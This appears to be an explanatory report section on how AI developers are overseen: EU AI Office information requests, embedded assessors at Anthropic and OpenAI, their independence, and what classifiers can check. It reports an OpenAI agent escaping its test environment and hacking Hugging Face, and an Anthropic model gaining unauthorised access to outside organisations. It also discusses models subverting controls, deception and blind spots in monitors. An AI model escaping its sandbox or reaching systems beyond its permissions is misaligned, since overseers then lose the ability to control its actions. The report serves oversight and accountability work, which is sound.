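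The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of models that pose systemic risks. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The requests went to more than 30 developers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). That is few enough for officials at the AI Office to read every reply themselves, without the kind of classifier the ASA needs to choose which of 60 million ads to look at.

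Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are testing the EU AI Office's powers. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office demanded information after deciding that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting.

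Both incidents began in testing, so a classifier that scanned only the companies' public products would have found neither. The incidents also raise the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

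#### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Six METR evaluators work in Anthropic's offices, and the company can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

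METR's work on Anthropic's research illustrates how access to private documents can reveal uncertainty that a public report omits. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain and acknowledged that the factor might exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A classifier that checked the public report for false statements would have had no obvious reason to flag the claim that the factor was below two.

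The public still has to take a good deal on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe how much they depended on evidence readers can't see.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

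Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception, and will accept no payment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

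Transluce describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees matter because "they tell you what you’re missing". For example, an employee might mention an unmonitored experiment, which an assessor could not discover by counting flags. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

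Even assessors who can talk to staff face limits on what they may publish. Apollo can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo can disclose when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

#### Independence

Shortly before METR's staff moved in, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke.

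METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR relies on good relations with AI companies and that this influenced some of its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but it stood by its conclusions.

The advertising industry funds the ASA, so the ASA isn't wholly independent of the firms it oversees either. But an advertiser can't stop the ASA from looking at a public ad.

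| | Content regulator with a classifier | EU AI Office | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can examine | Published content | Documents, answers and models they request | Selected internal models, records and sometimes staff |
| Who can limit access | Platforms, by blocking or deleting | Courts, if they read the law narrowly | The developer |
| Main powers | Seek removal, publish a ruling or, at some regulators, impose a fine | Fine the developer, or restrict or recall a model | Publish findings, subject to redactions |

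Overseers, like models, can share blind spots. METR assesses Anthropic and OpenAI and gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office. If its methods miss some kind of misbehaviour, all three may miss it. Using several assessors with different methods, as OpenAI is doing, reduces this risk.

### Which tasks suit a classifier?

Classifiers are most useful to the people who oversee AI developers when there are too many items to read, the fault is visible in the item itself, and a wrong flag wastes only a few minutes. Searching a developer's logs for known kinds of misbehaviour meets these conditions. OpenAI will show Transluce a large number of transcripts from earlier training and tests, and software could sort them for staff. The AI Office could also use software to find missing sections in the documents that developers send, though it has few enough that staff could check them without it.

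Other questions depend on facts that no single transcript contains. OpenAI wants outside assessors to examine its safety cases, structured arguments that it manages a given risk adequately. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the assessors would ask whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions they had set, and whether training rewards deception. A classifier could find suspicious examples in the training data, but someone would still have to work out what the training rewarded and ask why.

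| Task | What a classifier could do | What needs people with access |
|---|---|---|
| Find misbehaviour in logs | Flag known patterns | Judge the flags and read a random sample of unflagged tasks |
| Check a developer's documents | Flag missing sections and contradictions | Compare the documents with internal records |
| Establish whether monitors cover every use of a model | Compare lists of systems, if the lists are complete | Look for systems that the lists leave out |
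| Decide whether training rewards deception | Search for examples | Examine the rewards and run experiments |
| Learn what staff are worried about | Very little | Interview them in confidence |

METR said the non-public evidence in its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Software could have helped search the documents, but a person had to decide what to ask next.

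Assessors who use a classifier have to choose its supplier carefully. AI companies give METR access to their models, which it uses in its evaluations, research and engineering. If an assessor sorted Claude's logs with another version of Claude, both might miss the same faults. A model from another company would be safer only if the assessor had tested both models on the same known faults and found that they missed different ones.
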